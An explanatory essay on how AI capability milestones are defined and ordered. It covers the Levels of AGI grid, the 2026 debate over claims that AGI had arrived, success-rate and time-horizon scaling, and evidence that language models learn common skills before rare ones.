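# Why some levels of AI capability are expected before others

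## The milestones and the scales that rank them

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Chess programs kept improving, and for about twenty years no human has had a serious chance against the best of them. In the autumn of 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) developers and researchers were still arguing over whether any system matches a typical skilled adult across most kinds of work.

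A milestone is a stated level of AI capability that someone can date once a system reaches it. Forecasters usually put milestones in the same order. They expect AI to match a typical person on single tasks early, match experts across most work later, and surpass everyone at everything last. People use the same names for quite different thresholds, so it helps to know what the milestones measure before asking why anyone expects that order.

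### Tasks, benchmarks and success rates

A capability is something a system can do when given the right task, and a task is any piece of work whose result somebody can judge, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. A milestone usually covers a task distribution, meaning a set of tasks together with how often each one comes up. A model's overall success rate is the average of its success rates on those tasks, weighted by frequency. Suppose a model completes 90% of small program repairs and 20% of full redesigns. It will succeed on 83% of jobs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) at a firm where one job in ten is a redesign and the rest are small repairs, but on only 55% at a firm where half are redesigns.

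Nobody can test a system on every task in a large distribution, so researchers use a benchmark, a fixed sample of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. The median excludes players who gave up on a level, so it probably reflects slightly better play than an ordinary person's.

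We can date that result because it has a set of tasks, a human reference group and a rule for what counts as success. A milestone needs all three. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made this point when Information Age asked her about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She asked which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools.

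The success rate is the easiest of the three to leave out. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which are 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows. If these scores are treated as success rates and "can do it" means succeeding half the time, Astra can operate a computer but cannot automate office workflows. With a threshold of 80%, it can do neither.

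Test conditions need to be specified too. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (a harness is the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored up to 99.9% with the harness that kept its internal reasoning between moves, and up to 62.7% with the one that kept only the notes it wrote down.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with something like human breadth. The most useful attempt to break it into steps is *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023, last revised September 2025). It rates a system on performance, which is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly bounded set, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks,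 including learning new skills. The framework has five performance levels, plus a level 0 for software with no AI.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
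| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The placings are approximate, and Morris and colleagues wrote most of the discussion behind them in September 2023. The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent" is therefore a higher bar than it sounds. In medicine, it means matching the median doctor, which is much harder than matching the median adult. Forecasters' looser terms fit the rows well enough. "Median human" means better than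 half of a named reference group, "expert" means better than about 90% of it, and "superhuman" means better than everybody.

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues decline to say how many. They expect the required share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. They also write that to show a system is *not* at a given level, a tester need only find tasks that people typically can do and the system can't. This is in tension with allowing some failures. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but if a level tolerates a few failures, somebody still has to decide how many such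 tasks would disprove the claim.

A single system can fall in several cells at once, as Astra does. Against the people who played ARC-AGI-3, it is at least Competent, since it beat their median on nearly every level. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to an OpenAI figure cited in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Few professional mathematicians could come near that across so many specialities, which suggests Expert or better, though the score has no human percentile attached. On AutomationBench, it fails more than half the workflows, many of which are presumably routine for trained office staff, so there it looks Emerging, or at best on the lower edge of Competent. This pattern of performing far above people on some tasks and far below them on others is usually called jaggedness.

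Morris and colleagues noted that the chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and they rated the systems Emerging overall. Their main worry about the order in which skills arrive was safety, because a system that acquired strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. They also wrote that progress from level to level may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might advance faster from there, but they did not argue this at length. The percentiles can't settle the matter, because they rank people and don't measure how much time or computing power separates one level from the next. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 90th might take ten years in one field and three months in another.

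Other scales measure task length, the share of the economy that AI can run, or the share of AI research that AI does itself. The evaluation organisation METR measures task length with time horizons, which Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes as the length of job, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% or 80% success. Similarly, t-AGI grades a system by how much time its human competitors are given. OpenAI's charter roughly follows the economic scale when it defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra divides that scale into stages. An early marker on the research scale is the automated coder, a system that an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

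These axes do not convert into one another. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), attributes the contradictory verdicts on Astra to this mismatch. It says OpenAI measures economic value, the benchmark designer François Chollet measures learning efficiency, DeepMind looks for a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic looks for faster research.

### How the systems learn

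Several arguments about the order of AI capability levels depend on how developers train language models such as Astra, which happens in stages. In pre-training, the model reads an enormous quantity of mostly human-made text and learns to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). At every position it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The algorithm minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next word. The model's perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge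 about the world as well as grammar, which is why training on this one task produces a system that people can use for so many others.

Developers apply reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts a task, usually many times. A scoring procedure, such as a program's test suite or a human rater, gives each attempt a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts at a coding problem pass the tests, the model shifts towards whatever it did in those two. If all eight fail, a pass-or-fail score leaves no successful attempt to reinforce. The two stages therefore depend on each other. In an interview quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that better pre-training speeds up everything afterwards, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes while it tries out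 ideas and learns from its errors.

### The argument of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that he would leave it to readers to decide whether the model was AGI, but added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). According to Huxiu, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level idea. That weekend Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Brockman reshared this and, in a post of his own, dated the new era to "this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

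Huang's announcement gave three possible dates for AGI. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was here, by which he meant an AI able to create a billion-dollar company. He allowed that the company might be a short-lived viral app, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, observes that Huang's September post did not mention the test of creating a billion-dollar company.

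The critics mostly objected to the missing definition, and the AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a test or a threshold either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent sceptic of language models, accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had listed ten things that a well-educated adult can supposedly do, among them writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. They had proposed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus reckoned that Astra managed one or two. It would be possible to date when a system passed this test, which is a merit, but well-educated adults are an odd reference group because very few of them could write that screenplay. ARC Prize, on whose benchmark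 Astra had scored close to the maximum, said that it was not claiming the model was AGI, since the benchmark's games are closed and rule-bound in ways the world isn't.

Some of the disagreement disappears when you place the rival definitions on the grid, as Morris and colleagues did for several of them. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGI because of their breadth, and their definition corresponds to Emerging. The older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do corresponds to Competent. OpenAI's charter, which describes outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, best fits Exceptional. "AGI" can therefore mean level 1, 2 or 4. Someone using the first sense could date AGI to 2023 at the latest, and Agüera y Arcas still takes a similar view, telling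 Musser that AGI came when machines started to have language. Someone using the charter's sense would need evidence about most of the economy, and a score on a set of puzzle games provides very little of that.

A stated definition makes it much easier to argue about whether a model has reached a milestone, even when the answer is mixed. In November, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, whether Anthropic's newest model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He answered "almost". The model wrote six working games for a small keyboard from a single prompt, and its research paper was better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long and not publishable, and when the model built a course website, it did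 not notice that the site was dull. Someone could repeat the trials with other judges and tasks, reach a different verdict, and still be answering the same question.

People now also disagree about whether "superintelligence" has arrived. On 22 November Elon Musk announced on X that it had, two days after an Anthropic researcher said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that Musk named no model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied to Musk that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, and no robot to match an untrained eight-year-old. His objection would be close to decisive under a definition that covers all human work, but it would not count on the Levels grid, because Morris and colleagues do not require a general system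 to do physical tasks.

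## What follows from the definitions alone

Part of the expected order needs no evidence. If milestone B requires everything that milestone A requires, the two are nested, and A cannot come later than B. For example, any system that is better than 90% of radiologists at reading chest scans is also better than half of them. People still get such pairs wrong. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers have predicted that every occupation will be automated decades after every task, though occupations consist of tasks.

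This works only if everything else stays the same, including the tasks, the people in the comparison and the test conditions. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, so 90% with one harness and 90% with another are separate milestones, and reaching one does not imply reaching the other.

In the Levels of AGI grid, each performance level includes the ones below it, which fixes the order within each column. A system that is Expert at most cognitive tasks, for example, is also Competent at those tasks. If "narrow" means "at least one task", the grid's five levels and two columns give ten milestones and 45 pairs, and the definitions fix the order of 35 of those pairs. Each of the other ten compares a higher level on one task with a lower level on most tasks, such as "superhuman at something" and "median at most things". Chess engines became superhuman long ago, but the definitions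 did not require that milestone to come first. Plenty of people are decent at nearly everything and the best in the world at nothing, and a machine with that profile would have reached the general milestone first.

Nesting orders even fewer pairs if the narrow milestones are for a specific task, such as chess. Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach its level on most tasks, so a system could be Superhuman in general and still lose at chess. Reaching a general level then doesn't imply reaching any narrow level, and nesting orders only the 20 pairs that lie within a column. Requiring the level on all tasks would restore the 15 lost pairs, but it would also make the general milestones come later, possibly much later.

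### Ten tasks with invented dates

The table uses ten hypothetical tasks that AI first does well enough in 2012, 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024, 2025, 2027, 2030 and 2040. It shows when four milestones would be reached and how two changes would affect them.

| Requirement | Dates as listed | Last task takes twenty years longer | One system does all remaining tasks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some task (1 of 10) | 2012 | 2012 | 2012 |
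| Most tasks (6 of 10) | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Nearly all tasks (9 of 10) | 2030 | 2030 | 2024 |
| All tasks (10 of 10) | 2040 | 2060 | 2024 |

Delaying the last task delays only the "all tasks" milestone. That milestone is reached only when machines can do the hardest task, so faster progress on the others doesn't bring it forward. Similarly, under Amdahl's law, the part of a computer program that hasn't been sped up limits how much faster the whole program can run. The surveys' *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a milestone of this kind, because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that HLMI will come after the developments that forecasters ought to be watching. Someone who gives a date for HLMI is forecasting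 when machines will do the hardest task, which may be one that they haven't thought of.

The date for "most tasks" is less sensitive to delays. In the example, any of the last four tasks could take a century longer without changing that date. But going from nine tasks to ten takes a decade, and the Levels of AGI rule doesn't specify how close to the last task a general system has to come.

The length of the list matters too. Suppose the dates of *n* tasks fall independently and uniformly at random over a thirty-year period. The expected gap between the first and the last is 30 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) years, which is about 24.5 years for ten tasks and 29.4 for a hundred. Adding tasks to the list therefore widens the expected gap between "some task" and "all tasks", even if nothing about AI changes.

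That formula assumes that progress on one task is independent of progress on another. This is doubtful for language models, which pick up many skills in one training run. If each task's date is instead a shared date plus its own delay, and the delays are spread over only six years, the expected gap for ten tasks falls to about five years, however uncertain the shared date is. A forecaster could have no idea whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2070 and still be fairly confident that the milestones will come close together. In the extreme case, one system crosses all the remaining levels at once and the gap is zero, as in the last column of the table.

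Something like this happened with Atari video games. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long tested their systems on a set of 57 games, scoring each one against a human baseline. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among the leading earlier systems, MuZero beat the baseline on 51 games and R2D2 on 52, in many cases by a factor of ten or more, yet they often learned almost nothing on the rest. The hard games included Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, and Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first reward. Systems had long been able to beat the baseline on most games, but none had done so on all of them until the paper's own system, also called Agent57. By these figures, the thresholds of 53, 54, 55, 56 and 57 games were all first reached in March 2020.

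The Atari results also show that a milestone covering all tasks can come later than the date when the last task is first achieved, because a single system must have all the skills together. An agent called Never Give Up did well at games that demand a lot of exploration, a known weakness of its rivals, but it played Surround about as well as a random player. Another agent, R2D2, got the best possible score on Surround. The two together would presumably have covered more games than either did alone, but a pool of specialists is not a general system unless something can pick the right one for each task.

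### How often the system has to succeed

Required success rates are also nested. A system that completes a kind of job 99% of the time also meets the 80% and 50% thresholds, so AI can't reach 80% or 99% before it reaches 50%. The definitions don't determine how long the higher thresholds take, but METR's time horizons provide partial evidence.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that both were doubling about every 205 days. A factor of four is two doublings, and a factor of six is about 2.6. On that trend, models go from completing a job half the time to completing it 80% of the time in about 13 to 17 months.

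Nobody has measured the delay for 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The delay can instead be extrapolated with a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task (measured in human working time), so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate *p* is *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after they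 reach 50%, and 99% about three and a half years after.

The model's ratio for 80% is a little over three, which is smaller than the four to six that Kwa and colleagues measured. Ord has since dropped the idea of a constant risk. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on, and cites fits in which success declines as exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord's original model is the case κ = 1. Those fits put the 80% horizon at between a third and a seventh of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the measurements. They put the 99% horizon at between 1/110 and 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so at seven months per doubling, the wait between 50% and 99% success on tasks of a given length becomes roughly four to six years. This is a long extrapolation, and *Within-task hazards* adds that the curves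 cannot distinguish a risk that falls during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The 50% and 80% trends may also diverge. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they had begun to, though others suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates.

When milestones specify both a success rate and a task length, reaching one doesn't always imply reaching the other. For example, 50% success on ten-hour jobs doesn't imply 99% success on ten-minute jobs, or vice versa. In Ord's original model, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes, so it would reach the two milestones at almost the same time. In the later fits, its 99% horizon is between about thirty seconds and five and a half minutes, so it would reach the ten-hour milestone clearly first.

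### Whom the system has to beat

Richard Ngo, who proposed the t-AGI scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), compares systems with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. He writes that beating "most humans" at coding or chess isn't really well-defined. The median adult has never written a program. If such people are counted as scoring zero, a system that writes one line of working code beats most people. If they are given lessons first, the milestone depends on whether the lessons last a week or a year.

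The choice of comparison group can reverse the order in which an AI system passes the human median at two skills, even when its progress is the same. Suppose we score skill from 0 to 100. At coding, the median adult scores 2 and the median programmer 50. At conversation, which everybody practises, the median adult scores 50 and the median practised speaker 55. An AI system starts from zero at both and gains five points a year at coding and ten at conversation. Measured against all adults, it passes the median at coding within five months and at conversation after five years. Measured against practised people, it passes the median at conversation after five and a half years and at coding after ten.

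Atari shows how large the effect can be. The usual "human" score there comes from a person with two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that the median human world record was about 4,400% of that baseline, and they called it misleading to claim superhuman play based on the baseline. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that averaged more than 10,000% of the baseline but broke 24 world records across the 57 games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that, as of August 2025, no agent averaged even 80% of the best human scores. AI therefore became better than people at every Atari game in 2020 if "people" means near-beginners, but had still not done so five years later if it means record holders.

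Ngo's scale also gives the human competitors a time limit. Its steps are nested if the tasks stay the same, because more time rarely makes an expert worse, so a system that beats experts who have a day will also beat them when they have an hour. But his examples change the tasks at each step, from answering trivia questions at one second to negotiating business deals at a day and founding a startup at a month. With different tasks at each step, a system could negotiate the deals and still lose at some of the one-second tasks. Ngo expects that the first system to match experts on tasks of length 100*t* will be far better than any human on tasks of length *t*. Superhuman performance on short tasks would then come before expert performance on long ones, but this is a forecast that could turn out wrong.

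### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to waiting for a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had gone off and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI will have neither property, and that no level of capability has special significance. In their view, a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on, since the economic effects depend on new products, training, reorganisation and law, which take decades. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society.

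They also find fault with each way of defining the threshold. A definition based on economic impact depends on the state of the world as much as on the system, since an AI cannot outperform medical researchers, for example, if nobody lets it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are very hard to check, and benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now partly shares this view. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time, and that people will probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrives.

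We can date when an AI system crosses a line and compare that line with others, even though, as Narayanan and Kapoor persuasively argue, nothing need happen on that day. Nothing special happens to a child at 150 centimetres either, but her parents can record the day she reaches it and be sure that she reached 140 first. Michael Aird, a researcher quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a similar point about forecasting. He thinks it may be more useful to know when AI will reach various earlier levels, in what order and how far apart, than to know when it will reach the final one.

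The gaps between definitions of AGI matter more now than they used to, according to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, because AI that progresses unevenly can meet different definitions years apart. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met them all at about the same time, and the choice between them would hardly have mattered. She advises dropping the term and naming the specific change one expects, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree that automated AI research is worth watching for. They concede that AI might come to improve itself without limit and want early warning if it does, but they add that AGI could arrive long before or long after that.

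Their point that humans are a moving target weakens the ordering more. People shift to work that nobody has automated yet, and automated work loses much of its value, so a milestone such as "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" covers a different list of tasks each year. A system could pass in 2030 on the 2025 list and fail on the 2030 list, and the milestones for the two years would not be nested. Forecasters can avoid this by freezing the list. For example, the Forum post mentions measuring the fraction of 2020's cognitive tasks that AI has automated. That list stays fixed but covers less of the current economy each year.

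## Common skills before rare ones: the argument from training data

The way developers train language models suggests that the models will learn common skills before rare ones. In pre-training, a model practices only the skills its text calls for, and the internet holds far more cover letters than Hittite. A model should therefore write good cover letters before it can translate Hittite tablets, though this order doesn't follow from definitions alone.

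### Counting examples

Suppose a model needs *n* examples of a skill to learn it, and a fraction *f* of the passages in its training data call for that skill. A data set of *D* passages contains about *D* × *f* examples, so the model learns the skill at about *D* = *n*/*f*. A skill that needs 1,000 examples and appears in one passage in a million takes a billion passages to learn. If it appears in one passage in ten million, it takes ten billion. Ten times as much data therefore lets the model learn skills that are ten times rarer.

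Strictly, this argument orders skills by *n*/*f*, the number of examples a skill needs divided by how often it appears in the training data. If one skill is a hundred times more common than another but needs a hundred times as many examples, the model learns both at the same point. Researchers can estimate *f* by searching a body of text, but they can find *n* only by training models and testing them.

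The number of skills a model learns depends on how quickly frequency falls from common skills to rare ones. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. If the skill of rank *k* similarly has frequency *c*/*k*^*s*, and a model needs *n* examples to learn a skill, then after *D* training examples it has learned every skill up to rank (*cD*/*n*)^(1/*s*). Ten times the data then yields ten times as many skills when *s* is 1, but only about 3.2 times as many when *s* is 2.

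Human text is also finite. On this argument, if developers can collect at most *M* passages, a model will learn some skills late and will never learn from those passages any skill with a frequency below *n*/*M*.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a theory of how language models improve. The theory is meant to explain why average prediction error falls smoothly along a power law as developers add data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though particular abilities often appear suddenly.

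"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. A piece might be a fact or a procedure such as adding numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. The paper also assumes that some pieces reduce the error more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, it assumes that the *k*th most useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

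The smooth curve follows if each prediction depends on a single piece and every piece reduces error by the same amount when it is needed. A model with the first *K* pieces then has avoidable error proportional to the share of predictions that need a later piece. That share is the sum of the later pieces' frequencies, and it shrinks as *K*^−α. By the counting argument, *K* grows as *D*^(1/(α+1)), so the avoidable error falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). If model size limits learning instead, and each piece takes up the same number of parameters, the error falls as *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of parameters.

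Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each example consisted of 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 puzzles, and solving a puzzle meant telling whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies fell as rank to the power −1.4, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. A small network's performance on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then improved abruptly. The network learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and its average improvement across all of them followed a smooth power law. The mechanism can evidently work, but they had built its main assumptions into the data.

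For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. Across the first six models, the average error fell as *N*^−0.083, so halving it would take about 4,000 times as many parameters, though the largest model didn't fit the trend. This exponent implies that the frequencies of the pieces fall as *k*^−1.083. To check that figure, the researchers took 10,000 words that the smallest model had predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those on which further training would have adjusted its parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory,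 but so would many other slopes.

If the theory is right, the tail of rarely needed pieces is extremely long. With an exponent of 0.083, a model that has learned the million most useful pieces still lacks the relevant piece for about 30% of predictions, and one that has learned a billion lacks it for about 17%. These are shares of words in text, not of jobs in an economy, but they give a reason to expect a long wait between AI that can do most tasks and AI that can do nearly all of them.

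Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that models learn in discrete pieces. On most words, the Pythia models improved at several sizes rather than just one. They attribute this to several pieces contributing to the same prediction, but concede that learning may be gradual. They also treat the pieces as independent, but some skills presumably depend on others, so models would learn a common skill late if it had a rare prerequisite.

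A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps. Its "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, predicts that error falls equally fast with steps and with parameters. The number of skills learned would then grow in proportion to training time, however steeply skill frequencies fall. Common skills would still come first, but rare ones would follow more closely.

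### Tests with facts, images and ciphers

The most direct early test concerned facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

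To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the training data, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the model did badly both before and after the deletion. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their results therefore show that the questions were not confusing, but don't tell us whether people remember obscure facts as well as famous ones.

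Image models show a similar pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) compared how often a concept appeared in a model's training images and captions with how well the model classified, retrieved or generated pictures of it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Neither this result nor the trivia result shows the sudden jump that a single threshold *n* would produce, but if thresholds vary from fact to fact, the average across many facts will rise gradually.

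Models have to learn skills as well as facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares pairs of tasks that take the same steps but appear in text at very different rates. One pair uses a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People usually write about shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded at least half of the sentences at each of those shifts, but less than 3% at the other 22. The table gives its accuracy on several pairs.

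| Task | More common version | GPT-4 | Less common version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Write in a play language | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" | 39% | An invented twin, which adds "-uv" | 13% |
| Calculate | 9/5 × *x* + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × *x* + 31 | 0% |
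| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

The last two rows are the most convincing. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in web text than reverse alphabetical order, and the accuracy gap is large. Descending order is mentioned only 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and the accuracy gap disappears. Frequency doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, the most common shift in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of shifts.

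They also found that the probability of the answer affects accuracy, even when a task has only one correct answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-13 messages when the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13% when it was a jumble of words. In effect, a predictor combines how well each candidate answer fits the question with how likely that answer is as a piece of text. When the fit is at all uncertain, the prediction shifts towards more familiar text.

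### Reasoning models and agents

Those results come from models that answered immediately. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on the first prominent one, OpenAI's o1. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. For example, o1 scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms and 100% on first-letter ones. The gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with *i*, and on some rare tasks o1 wrote far more intermediate text to reach the same accuracy as on common ones. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

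*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows how that last effect can arise in another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. When the original text was a random string of letters, the model often rejected its decodings because they looked like nonsense, and it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

Newer models store nearly everything in Wikipedia but can't always retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions in both directions (who played first at this club, and where this band first played). The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth.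 Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Reasoning added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for obscure ones, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning improved factual recall in every model and data set it covered.

Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times BLOOM's size, to answer questions about rare facts well. That now looks too pessimistic, although even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is a fairly prominent source. The old pattern is easy to see on more obscure material. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which sources disagree. In under 3% of cases, the three strongest models failed to recall any verified answer. Recalling all the accounts was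 much harder. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.48%, and the best open model with more than a trillion parameters averaged 52.38%.

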